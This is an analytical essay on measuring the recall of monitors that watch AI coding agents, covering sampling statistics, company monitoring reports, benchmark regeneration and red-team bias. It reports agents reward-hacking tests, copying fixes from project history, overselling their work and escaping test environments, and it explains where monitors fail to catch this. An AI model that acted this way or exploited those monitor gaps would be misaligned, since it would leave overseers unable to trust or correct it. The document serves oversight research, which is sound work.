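A developer can avoid assumptions about old agents by testing the monitor on the new agent's ordinary work. Reviewers draw a random sample of the agent's runs, label whether the agent cheated in each one, and count how many of the cheating runs the monitor flagged. These runs are on-policy, so they contain the agent's own cheats in their actual proportions and, if the monitor was already in use, the agent's reactions to it. Labeling takes a lot of work, though, because a well-behaved agent cheats so rarely that reviewers must read many harmless runs to find each cheating one.

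### How many runs to label

The margin of error on recall depends on how many positives the sample contains, however many harmless runs come with them. For a 95% margin of m around a recall of r,

positives needed ≈ 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

Estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points therefore takes about 138 positives. If 0.8% of runs are positives, as Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, finding that many takes about 17,300 randomly sampled runs. METR reviewed fewer than a sixth as many runs by hand for MALT.

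Showing only that recall is above some minimum takes fewer positives. If true recall were 95%, the chance of catching n positives in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So catching all of 59 positives supports the claim that recall is above 95%, with 95% confidence. But a monitor with a true recall of 99% would still fail this test about 45% of the time by missing at least one positive. If one miss is allowed, supporting the same claim takes 93 positives.

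| Share of runs that are positives | Random runs to find 138 positives | Random runs to find 59 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 17,300 | 7,400 |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 3,400 | 1,400 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 220 | 94 |

These figures are for overall recall. A developer who wants the same margin for one type of cheat needs 138 positives of that type. If special-casing makes up 5% of an agent's cheats and the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the developer would have to label about 346,000 runs to find that many.

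### The bias from checking only flagged runs

To save effort, companies usually have people review only what the monitor flags. This measures the monitor's precision but not how much it misses, because reviewers never see the activity it didn't flag. Statisticians who study medical tests call the resulting error verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive.

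Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and the monitor flags 200, of which reviewers find that 80 are real positives. Precision is 40%. Someone who treated those 80 as all the positives would put recall at 100%. Now suppose the reviewers also read a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and find 2 positives. Scaling up gives

missed positives ≈ 9,800 × 2 / 500 ≈ 39

recall ≈ 80 / (80 + 39) ≈ 67%

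The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two misses. With 2 positives found in 500 unflagged runs, the true rate among unflagged runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the monitor may have missed between 5 and 141 positives. The 95% interval for recall is roughly 36% to 94%. Reading four times as many unflagged runs and finding four times as many positives would narrow it only to about 51–83%.

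With so few misses, a single labelling error can also change the estimate a lot. If one of the two misses was really an honest run, the estimate rises to 80%, and if the reviewers overlooked a third miss, it falls to 58%. The false positive rate, by contrast, is about 1.2% whether the monitor missed 5 positives or 141.

### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can get more from the same number of labels by reading more of the runs that nearly triggered a flag. They divide the unflagged runs into bands by the monitor's score, sample each band at its own rate, and scale up each band separately:

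missed positives ≈ sum over bands of (runs in band × positives found / runs read)

Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged runs scored just below the threshold and include 32 of the 39 missed positives, while the other 9,000 scored low and include 7. If reviewers label 500 unflagged runs chosen at random, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 27. If they instead label 200 random runs from the group just below the threshold and 300 from the low-scoring group, the standard error falls to about 17. Simple random sampling would need more than 1,100 labels to match that.

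The saving disappears if the monitor gives its worst misses very low scores, and some monitors do. o4-mini gave a score of 0 to the MALT run in which an agent replaced the clock function. Reviewers must therefore keep reading low-scoring runs, and a single positive there changes the recall estimate a lot because, in this example, each run they read from the lower band represents 30 runs. If they found 8 positives in the upper band and none in the lower band, they would estimate recall at 71%. Also finding one in the lower band would reduce the estimate to 56%.

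The bands can also come from a different model's scores. The formula works equally well with them, and they may be better at picking out harmful runs that the monitor under test scores as harmless.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer could also have a stronger, slower language model label every run and then use a few human labels to correct its mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the general method in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). As *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes it, the method first makes an estimate from predictions on unlabelled data, then removes the bias with a "rectifier" calculated from labelled data. For the share of positives among unflagged runs, the formula is

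estimated share = average machine label over all runs + average of (human label − machine label) over the runs people read

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimate. Suppose the stronger model, as judge, labels 59 of the 9,800 unflagged runs as positives, or 0.6%. People read a random 500 of these runs and find 2 positives. The judge labelled those 2 correctly but also labelled one honest run as a positive, so the average correction is −1/500, or −0.2 percentage points, and the estimated share of positives is 0.4%. That again implies about 39 misses and a recall of 67%, but the standard error on the number of misses falls from about 27 to about 19, nearly as much as it would with twice as many human labels.

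The judge can be biased in either direction, because the correction removes the bias on average. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's confidence intervals were valid, whereas treating predictions as true labels generally gave invalid results. But the human labels have to come from a random sample of the same runs. Labels from the previous agent would correct for the judge's errors on that agent, which may differ from its errors on the new one.

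When misbehaviour is rare, the judge must also be very accurate. The uncertainty in the correction depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree, so the method helps only if disagreements are rarer than positives. If 0.4% of runs are positives, a judge that is right 99% of the time makes more than twice as many errors as there are positives. The standard error would then be about 42, which is larger than with the human labels alone. Analysts can limit this increase by giving the judge's labels less weight.

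Reviewers could combine the two methods by reading all 59 runs that the judge labelled as positives and 441 of the 9,741 that it cleared. If they confirmed 35 of the first group and found no positives in the second, they would have found 35 positives that the monitor missed. But finding none in 441 runs only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.7% of the cleared runs are positives. As many as 66 more misses could remain, so recall could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Better machine labels can reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, but someone still has to read runs that neither the monitor nor the judge flagged.

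### Anthropic's search for incidents

All of these estimates assume that the developer has a complete list of the agent's runs to sample from, but Anthropic found that getting one can be a problem in itself. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic used an AI agent to look for runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, reviewed 141,006 of them, and identified three incidents within a day. The earliest was from April, and neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

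The search had missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. This run was never among those under review, so no monitor had misjudged it. A monitor's recall in practice is therefore its recall on the runs it reads, multiplied by the share of all positives that are among those runs.

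Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many with no connection to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but four successes out of four are consistent with recall as low as 40%. The four incidents were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search and all four took place in exercises built by the same partner. An agent that did serious harm without any sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage.

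Random sampling could not have settled the question either. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. If reviewers had read 3,000 of the transcripts that the first stage set aside and found no incidents, they would have shown only that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, so more than 470,000 could still have done so. A targeted search is the only practical way to find events this rare, but nobody can put a useful margin of error on what it missed.

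### What companies report about their monitors

Human reviewers see very little of what AI companies' own agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiled the published figures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering and summarising. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the platform produces about 50 to 100 million a week. At 50 a week, labelling 17,300 random runs would take more than six years, and the company would have replaced the agent many times by then. The 50 are also not a random sample, because the monitors and filters selected them.

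Each step between the agent and the reviewer can lose positives. If the steps fail independently, the recall of the whole process is

coverage × monitor's recall × share of flags that survive filtering × share that reviewers recognise

If the four steps had success rates of 95%, 90%, 80% and 90% (invented values), the whole process would catch only 62% of misbehaviour. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing only part of this calculation. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged attacks get through the later filters and reach a person.

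Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before the July incidents, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Those flags concerned flawed training environments rather than agents' runs, but the dismissals show that a human verdict isn't always a reliable label.

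OpenAI described its own system in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026). According to Pistillo and colleagues, its monitors read whole conversations, reportedly within 30 minutes after they end, in most of the settings where OpenAI uses its frontier models. The figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding trajectories were sent to human review. As evidence that the monitoring works, OpenAI reports that the monitors flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently.

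GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 runs, obviously in 30 and subtly in 70. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and 40% of the subtle ones, and employees report 20 of the obvious cases. The monitor would have caught every reported case, but its recall would be 58%.

Comparing a monitor with a second detector is a sound method in principle. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many animals from one round of trapping turn up in the next. But the two detectors must be independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to catch a case employees notice than one they overlook. That is probably not true here, since both people and monitors are likely to detect something as conspicuous as an agent deleting a database. OpenAI's result is still useful as a minimum check,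 because a monitor that missed cases employees had noticed would be inadequate.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the steps after the monitor by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Real positives are rare, but a developer can plant as many flaws as it wants. The planted flaws are off-policy, though, so they can show that the process loses flags but not how well it catches the agent's own misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

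Outside assessors working inside a company could check all this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR pilot that examined most of the questions about a monitor's coverage and accuracy. It also warns that such findings can quickly become outdated because companies keep changing their monitoring.

### A study of 8,600 coding transcripts

Outside these companies, the study of 8,600 real coding transcripts mentioned earlier shows how much machine labelling can achieve on ordinary use. The researchers looked for overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than it is, and for cases where an agent weakened or skipped a check on its own work without permission.

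They wrote detailed instructions for judging each behaviour, with help from Claude Fable, and tried them on 100 random runs. They then read the cases judged severe, compared the results with a small set of human labels, and rewrote the instructions. Claude Opus 5 used the new instructions to judge the transcripts. To reduce false alarms, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed cases the judge called severe, made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, and decided whether the verdict should stand. The final rates of severe cases were 1.8% for overselling and 1.9% for weakening checks, or roughly 160 transcripts each.

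Most of the cases checked were ones the judge had already called severe. This checking could remove false alarms but rarely find misses, so the true rates may well be higher. The researchers say lies of omission were especially hard to detect, because finding them means checking the whole transcript for something that never happened. A transcript also often has too little information to show how much a skipped test mattered.

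People would learn much more about the judge from a random check of the remaining transcripts. If they read 500 of the roughly 8,440 in which it found no severe weakening of checks, and agreed with it every time, they could be 95% confident that it had missed no more than about 50 severe cases. Its recall on severe cases would then be at least 76%, assuming that all its severe verdicts were right. Such a check is practical here because severe cases make up nearly 2% of transcripts, rather than one in many millions.

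The sets have limits as a test for other monitors, although each has 160 cases, more than the 138 positives in the earlier calculation. They contain only cases that Opus 5 recognised, so another language model with the same blind spots would score well on them and still miss whatever Opus 5 missed. The cases also have limited variety, because almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user's sessions. They come from several models that people used for different tasks, so they don't show the mix of failures for any one agent.

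### Failures that have not happened yet

Testing on real activity can begin only once the agent is running. A developer deciding whether to release a new agent has no real activity to test on, and by the time reviewers have labelled enough of it, the agent may have done the harm the monitor was supposed to catch. Even when a monitor flags an agent quickly, stopping the agent can take time. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A developer can reduce the risk by first giving the agent limited access and few tasks, though those early runs may not include the situations in which it would misbehave most.

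Real activity also provides little evidence about severe failures that have not yet occurred. If reviewers labelled a million runs perfectly and found no severe failure, the rate could still be as high as three in a million. On a platform with 50 million runs a week, that would be 150 severe failures a week. The monitor's recall on such failures could be anything from 0% to 100%, because there would be no examples to test it on. High recall on everyday cheating doesn't show that the monitor would catch a severe failure, which may look nothing like an edited test. For example, Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, and no amount of labelled everyday coding would have revealed that weakness.

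## Regenerating the benchmark for each new agent

Regenerating a benchmark means giving its tasks to the new agent and recording what the agent does, instead of reusing old agents' trajectories. A developer can then test a monitor on the new trajectories before the agent starts work. The developer can reuse the tasks and the software that checks the results, but not the labels.

### A refresh step by step

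Take a benchmark that consists of an old agent's runs on 200 coding tasks. To refresh it, a developer would:

1. Run the new agent several times on each task, with the same tools, time limits and instructions as before.
2. Label each run by its outcome and by human review, without using the monitor under test.
3. Match each positive with harmless runs by the same agent on the same task.
4. Set aside some of the tasks, with all their runs, until the monitor's prompt and threshold are final.
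5. Keep the old set, and run every new monitor on it too.

If the developer keeps the tools and instructions fixed, a change in the monitor's score comes from the new model. The developer can run the agent a second time with new tools, if it will be deployed with them, to see what difference they make.

Outcome checks can label many of the runs. Comparing the test files before and after a run shows whether the agent edited a test. Hidden tests expose special-casing, because a special-cased program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. In tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so any agent that passes has cheated. None of these checks catches an agent that misreports its work without touching the tests, so people also need to read a random sample of the runs that these checks don't flag.

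If the monitor under test picked out the positives, its recall would be 100% by construction. A separate automated search avoids this but can also miss positives, like the search that missed the fourth incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A monitor can score well on MALT's sandbagging data just by recognising an agent's style, and matching prevents this. The agent may cheat every time on some tasks, which leaves no harmless run to match. A repaired version of the task, with tests that agree with the specification, can provide a harmless run. But matched runs come mostly from tasks where the agent is tempted to cheat, so they don't represent its ordinary work. The developer needs a separate random sample of harmless runs to measure the false positive rate.

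The developer should set aside whole tasks rather than single runs, because an agent often repeats the same cheat on the same task. The set also stops being unseen once someone uses it to choose between monitors. A developer who tries twenty prompts on the set and keeps the best one needs a new unseen set to measure that prompt's recall.

Regeneration works badly when the new agent finds the old tasks easy, because it may rarely cheat on them and so produce few positives. With five runs on each of 200 tasks, an agent that cheats in 20% of runs produces 200 positives, and one that cheats in 2% produces 20. If a monitor catches 16 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 58% to 92%.

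The agent may also behave better because it recognises the tasks as tests. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that such awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. That assessment tested a model rather than a monitor, but regenerated trajectories come from similar tests and could be unrepresentative for the same reason.

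### Old and new agents, old and new monitors

A company may upgrade its monitor at about the same time as its agent, since both are usually language models. If the score then changes, the company needs to know which upgrade was responsible. With the old recordings and the regenerated ones, it can run both monitors on both agents. These invented results assume 150 positives from each agent:

| Runs produced by | Old monitor: recall / false positive rate | New monitor: recall / false positive rate |
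|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 88% / 5% | 92% / 6% |
| New agent | 62% / 9% | 80% / 6% |

Changing only the agent lowers recall from 88% to 62%, and changing the monitor as well raises it to 80%. A company that tested only the old pair and the new pair would see recall fall from 88% to 80%, and might wrongly blame the new monitor.

The size of each effect depends on which change comes first. If the monitor changes first, the detection rate rises by 4 points on the old agent's runs, then falls by 12 when the agent changes. The total is a loss of 8 points in either order, but the new monitor's advantage over the old one is 14 points larger on the new agent than on the old agent. A developer with only the old recordings would have seen the 4-point gain and might have decided that it was too small to justify the upgrade. If the new monitor had instead caught 55% of the new agent's cheats, it would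 still have scored higher on the old recordings but would have been the worse monitor for the new agent.

The old monitor's recall falls on the new agent while its false positive rate rises. It has therefore become worse at telling the new agent's cheats from its honest work, and resetting the threshold can't fix that.

With 150 positives per agent, the margin of error on the 26-point fall is about 9 points. The comparison between the old and new monitors can be more precise because both read the same runs. If the new monitor catches 33 of the new agent's cheats that the old one missed, and misses 6 that the old one caught, the margin on its 18-point gain is about 8 points. The margin would be 10 points if each monitor had read a different set of runs.

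### Behaviour that has no label yet

People who label a new agent's runs mostly find the cheats they already know about. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Some agents ran a command that lists a project's past changes, found the correct fix there and copied it. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheat only after reading a report that described the problem.

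The tool Hodoscope compares groups of runs, such as a new agent's and an old agent's on the same tasks, and points out whatever is unusually common in one group to a human reviewer, who does the judging. Regenerating the benchmark produces the runs needed for this comparison.

The tool first splits each trajectory into single actions. A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason, and leaves out details specific to the project. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions, and Hodoscope uses these to place every action on a flat map. At each point p on the map it then calculates

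difference(p) = density of this group's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

The reviewer reads actions from the areas where the difference is large and decides whether they are harmless. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order that favours these areas but spreads the choices across the map, so that the reviewer doesn't keep seeing the same behaviour.

The tool uncovered a new problem in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that is missing from a project. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions searching the project's history. The history still contained the missing code, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so there were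 probably 16 tasks, which would make a 12.5-point loss only two tasks. Chance could explain a loss that small for any one model, but it is unlikely to explain why all five scores fell.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed cheat. They repeated the test with Hodoscope's comparison between groups switched off, so that Hodoscope favoured the most common behaviour in one group.

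| Test | Groups compared | Random order | Hodoscope without comparison | Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Different models | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | Different models | 29 | 4 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | Possible and impossible tasks | 91 | 62 | 4 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. But comparing groups made much difference only on ImpossibleBench, where both groups came from GPT-5. In the two tests that compared different models, looking at one model's most common behaviour did almost as well. So the evidence that comparing a new agent with an old one speeds up the search is weaker than the overall figures suggest.

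The measure also stops at the first cheat, so it doesn't show how many kinds of cheating the reviewer would find. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the tool will work poorly on a cheat that is equally common in every group, or so rare that it forms no cluster. An unknown cheat that the new agent shares with the old one could go unnoticed at every refresh.

Once reviewers have found a new cheat, they may want to describe it in the monitor's prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried this by adding six examples from Hodoscope to a monitoring prompt for ImpossibleBench. AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1, and barely changed for GPT-5.4-nano. But for the strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and recall at a 5% false positive rate dropped from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus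 on particular hacks. A developer who added examples at every refresh could make a good monitor worse without noticing, unless they kept the old set to test it on.

### Cases from red teams

Some failures are too rare to appear even if the developer reruns the tasks many times. A red team, a group that deliberately tries to produce failures, can supply examples. Its members may be the developer's own staff, contractors or outside evaluators. The public often learns little about what they find. For example, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) states that the pair's 61-page report went only to OpenAI staff and covers the system as it stood on July 21.

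As with Anthropic's incidents, one missed case can refute a claim that a monitor catches everything of that kind, but the share of cases it catches is much harder to interpret. Members' skills and access affect which cases a red team finds, and the team tends to reuse ideas that work. A hundred cases built from four ideas may carry little more information than four cases. Another team with other ideas could get a very different catch rate from the same monitor, so red-team results are better suited to searching for worst-case recall than to estimating average recall.

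A team that keeps only the cases the monitor got wrong adds a further bias. For *Beat the AI* (2020), a study of reading comprehension, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had people write questions about short passages while a model tried to answer them, and kept the questions that the model got wrong. They did this with three models of increasing strength and collected 12,000 questions with each. Each model had failed the questions in its own set, so that set could not be used to compare it fairly with other models.

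The same selection can distort the ranking of monitors that weren't used to make it. Suppose monitors A and B each catch 80% of an agent's cheats and monitor C catches 60%. The red team keeps only the cheats that A misses. B is a similar model to A and catches only half of these. C's mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it still catches 60% and ranks above B.

| Monitor | Recall on all the agent's cheats | Recall on the red team's cases |
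|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

C ranks first on the red team's cases but last of the three on the agent's cheats as a whole. The red team's cases are still useful for finding and fixing A's weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues likewise found that questions written to defeat a weak model were still good for training a much stronger one.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a platform on which people could write new examples against newer models over repeated rounds. The paper conceded that this could not account for future models, and proposed using a mixture of different models as an approximation. A red team could similarly test its attempts against several unrelated monitors, or could work without seeing any verdicts. It could also record its failed attempts. If it saves only the 30 cases that a monitor missed, readers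 can't tell whether the monitor missed 30 out of 40 attempts or 30 out of 4,000.

### When to refresh

Companies usually replace an agent on a single day, so a developer can refresh the benchmark after an event such as this instead of on a fixed schedule. Not every event requires a completely new benchmark.

| Event | What to do first |
|---|---|
| New model | Rerun all the tasks and relabel the results |
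| New tools | Rerun the tasks that could use them, with and without the tools |
| Longer runs | Check false alarms on long harmless runs, then add longer tasks |
| Reasoning becomes more or less visible | Test the monitor on existing runs with the reasoning removed, then rerun the tasks |
| The share of runs flagged changes | Label a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs |

The flag rate is the easiest of these to track. If a monitor normally flags 6% of 10,000 runs a week, chance alone will usually move that rate by less than half a percentage point, so a rise to 7% deserves attention. But the flag rate can stay the same while the monitor gets worse. With a prevalence of 2%, a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, a monitor flags 6.6% of runs. If a new agent lowers recall to 45% and raises the false positive rate to 5.8%, the monitor still flags 6.6%, so a developer who tracked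 only the flag rate would miss the loss of nearly half the monitor's recall.

Each refresh makes scores harder to compare over time. If one monitor caught 85% of the positives in last year's set and a newer monitor catches 75% in this year's, the newer monitor may be worse, or the new agent's cheats may be harder to catch. Exam boards have a similar problem when they set new questions every year, and they often repeat a few old ones so that they can compare results. A developer can keep some of the same tasks in every version of the benchmark, and can also run one unchanged reference monitor on each version.

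Suppose the reference monitor caught 80% of the cheats in last year's set and 62% in this year's. The developer's first monitor beat it by 5 points last year, and the replacement beats it by 13 this year, which suggests the set became harder and the monitor improved. This assumes the harder cheats affect every monitor about equally. The developer can check that with the two-by-two comparison if it still has both monitors. An open-weight model makes a good reference because no company can withdraw it.

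### What outsiders ask for and find

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures about the monitoring of their in-house agents: the share of agents' output that they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer at the end of the monitoring process, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection. GovAI also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the figures for reviewers mean little.

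Companies could follow all of these recommendations without saying which agent the attacks imitate. A company could publish all four figures from attacks that resemble the work of an agent it retired a year earlier. The request for realism would prevent this only if the company rechecked the resemblance for each new agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on the company's offline monitoring and how the company evaluates it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because of the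 models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal report and ran no tests of their own, so they can't measure how much weaker the monitoring is. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing from it. Outsiders can't check the reviewers' judgement without the withheld examples, but the judgement is a reason to treat a company's published monitor scores as optimistic.

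Companies and assessors date their evidence, but no developer or standard appears to set an expiry date for monitor evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. Anthropic's August report covers its models as of July 15, before the company released Claude Opus 5. Readers can use these dates to work out which agents the evidence could have come from.

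According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic instead argued in an earlier report that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. For a monitor's score, a narrow scope would work better than an expiry date, because the score can become outdated the day a company switches agents but may hold for a long time if nothing changes. A developer could publish the score with the agent's model version, its tools, the longest run in the test and whether the monitor saw the agent's reasoning, and withdraw the score when any of these no longer matches the agent in use.
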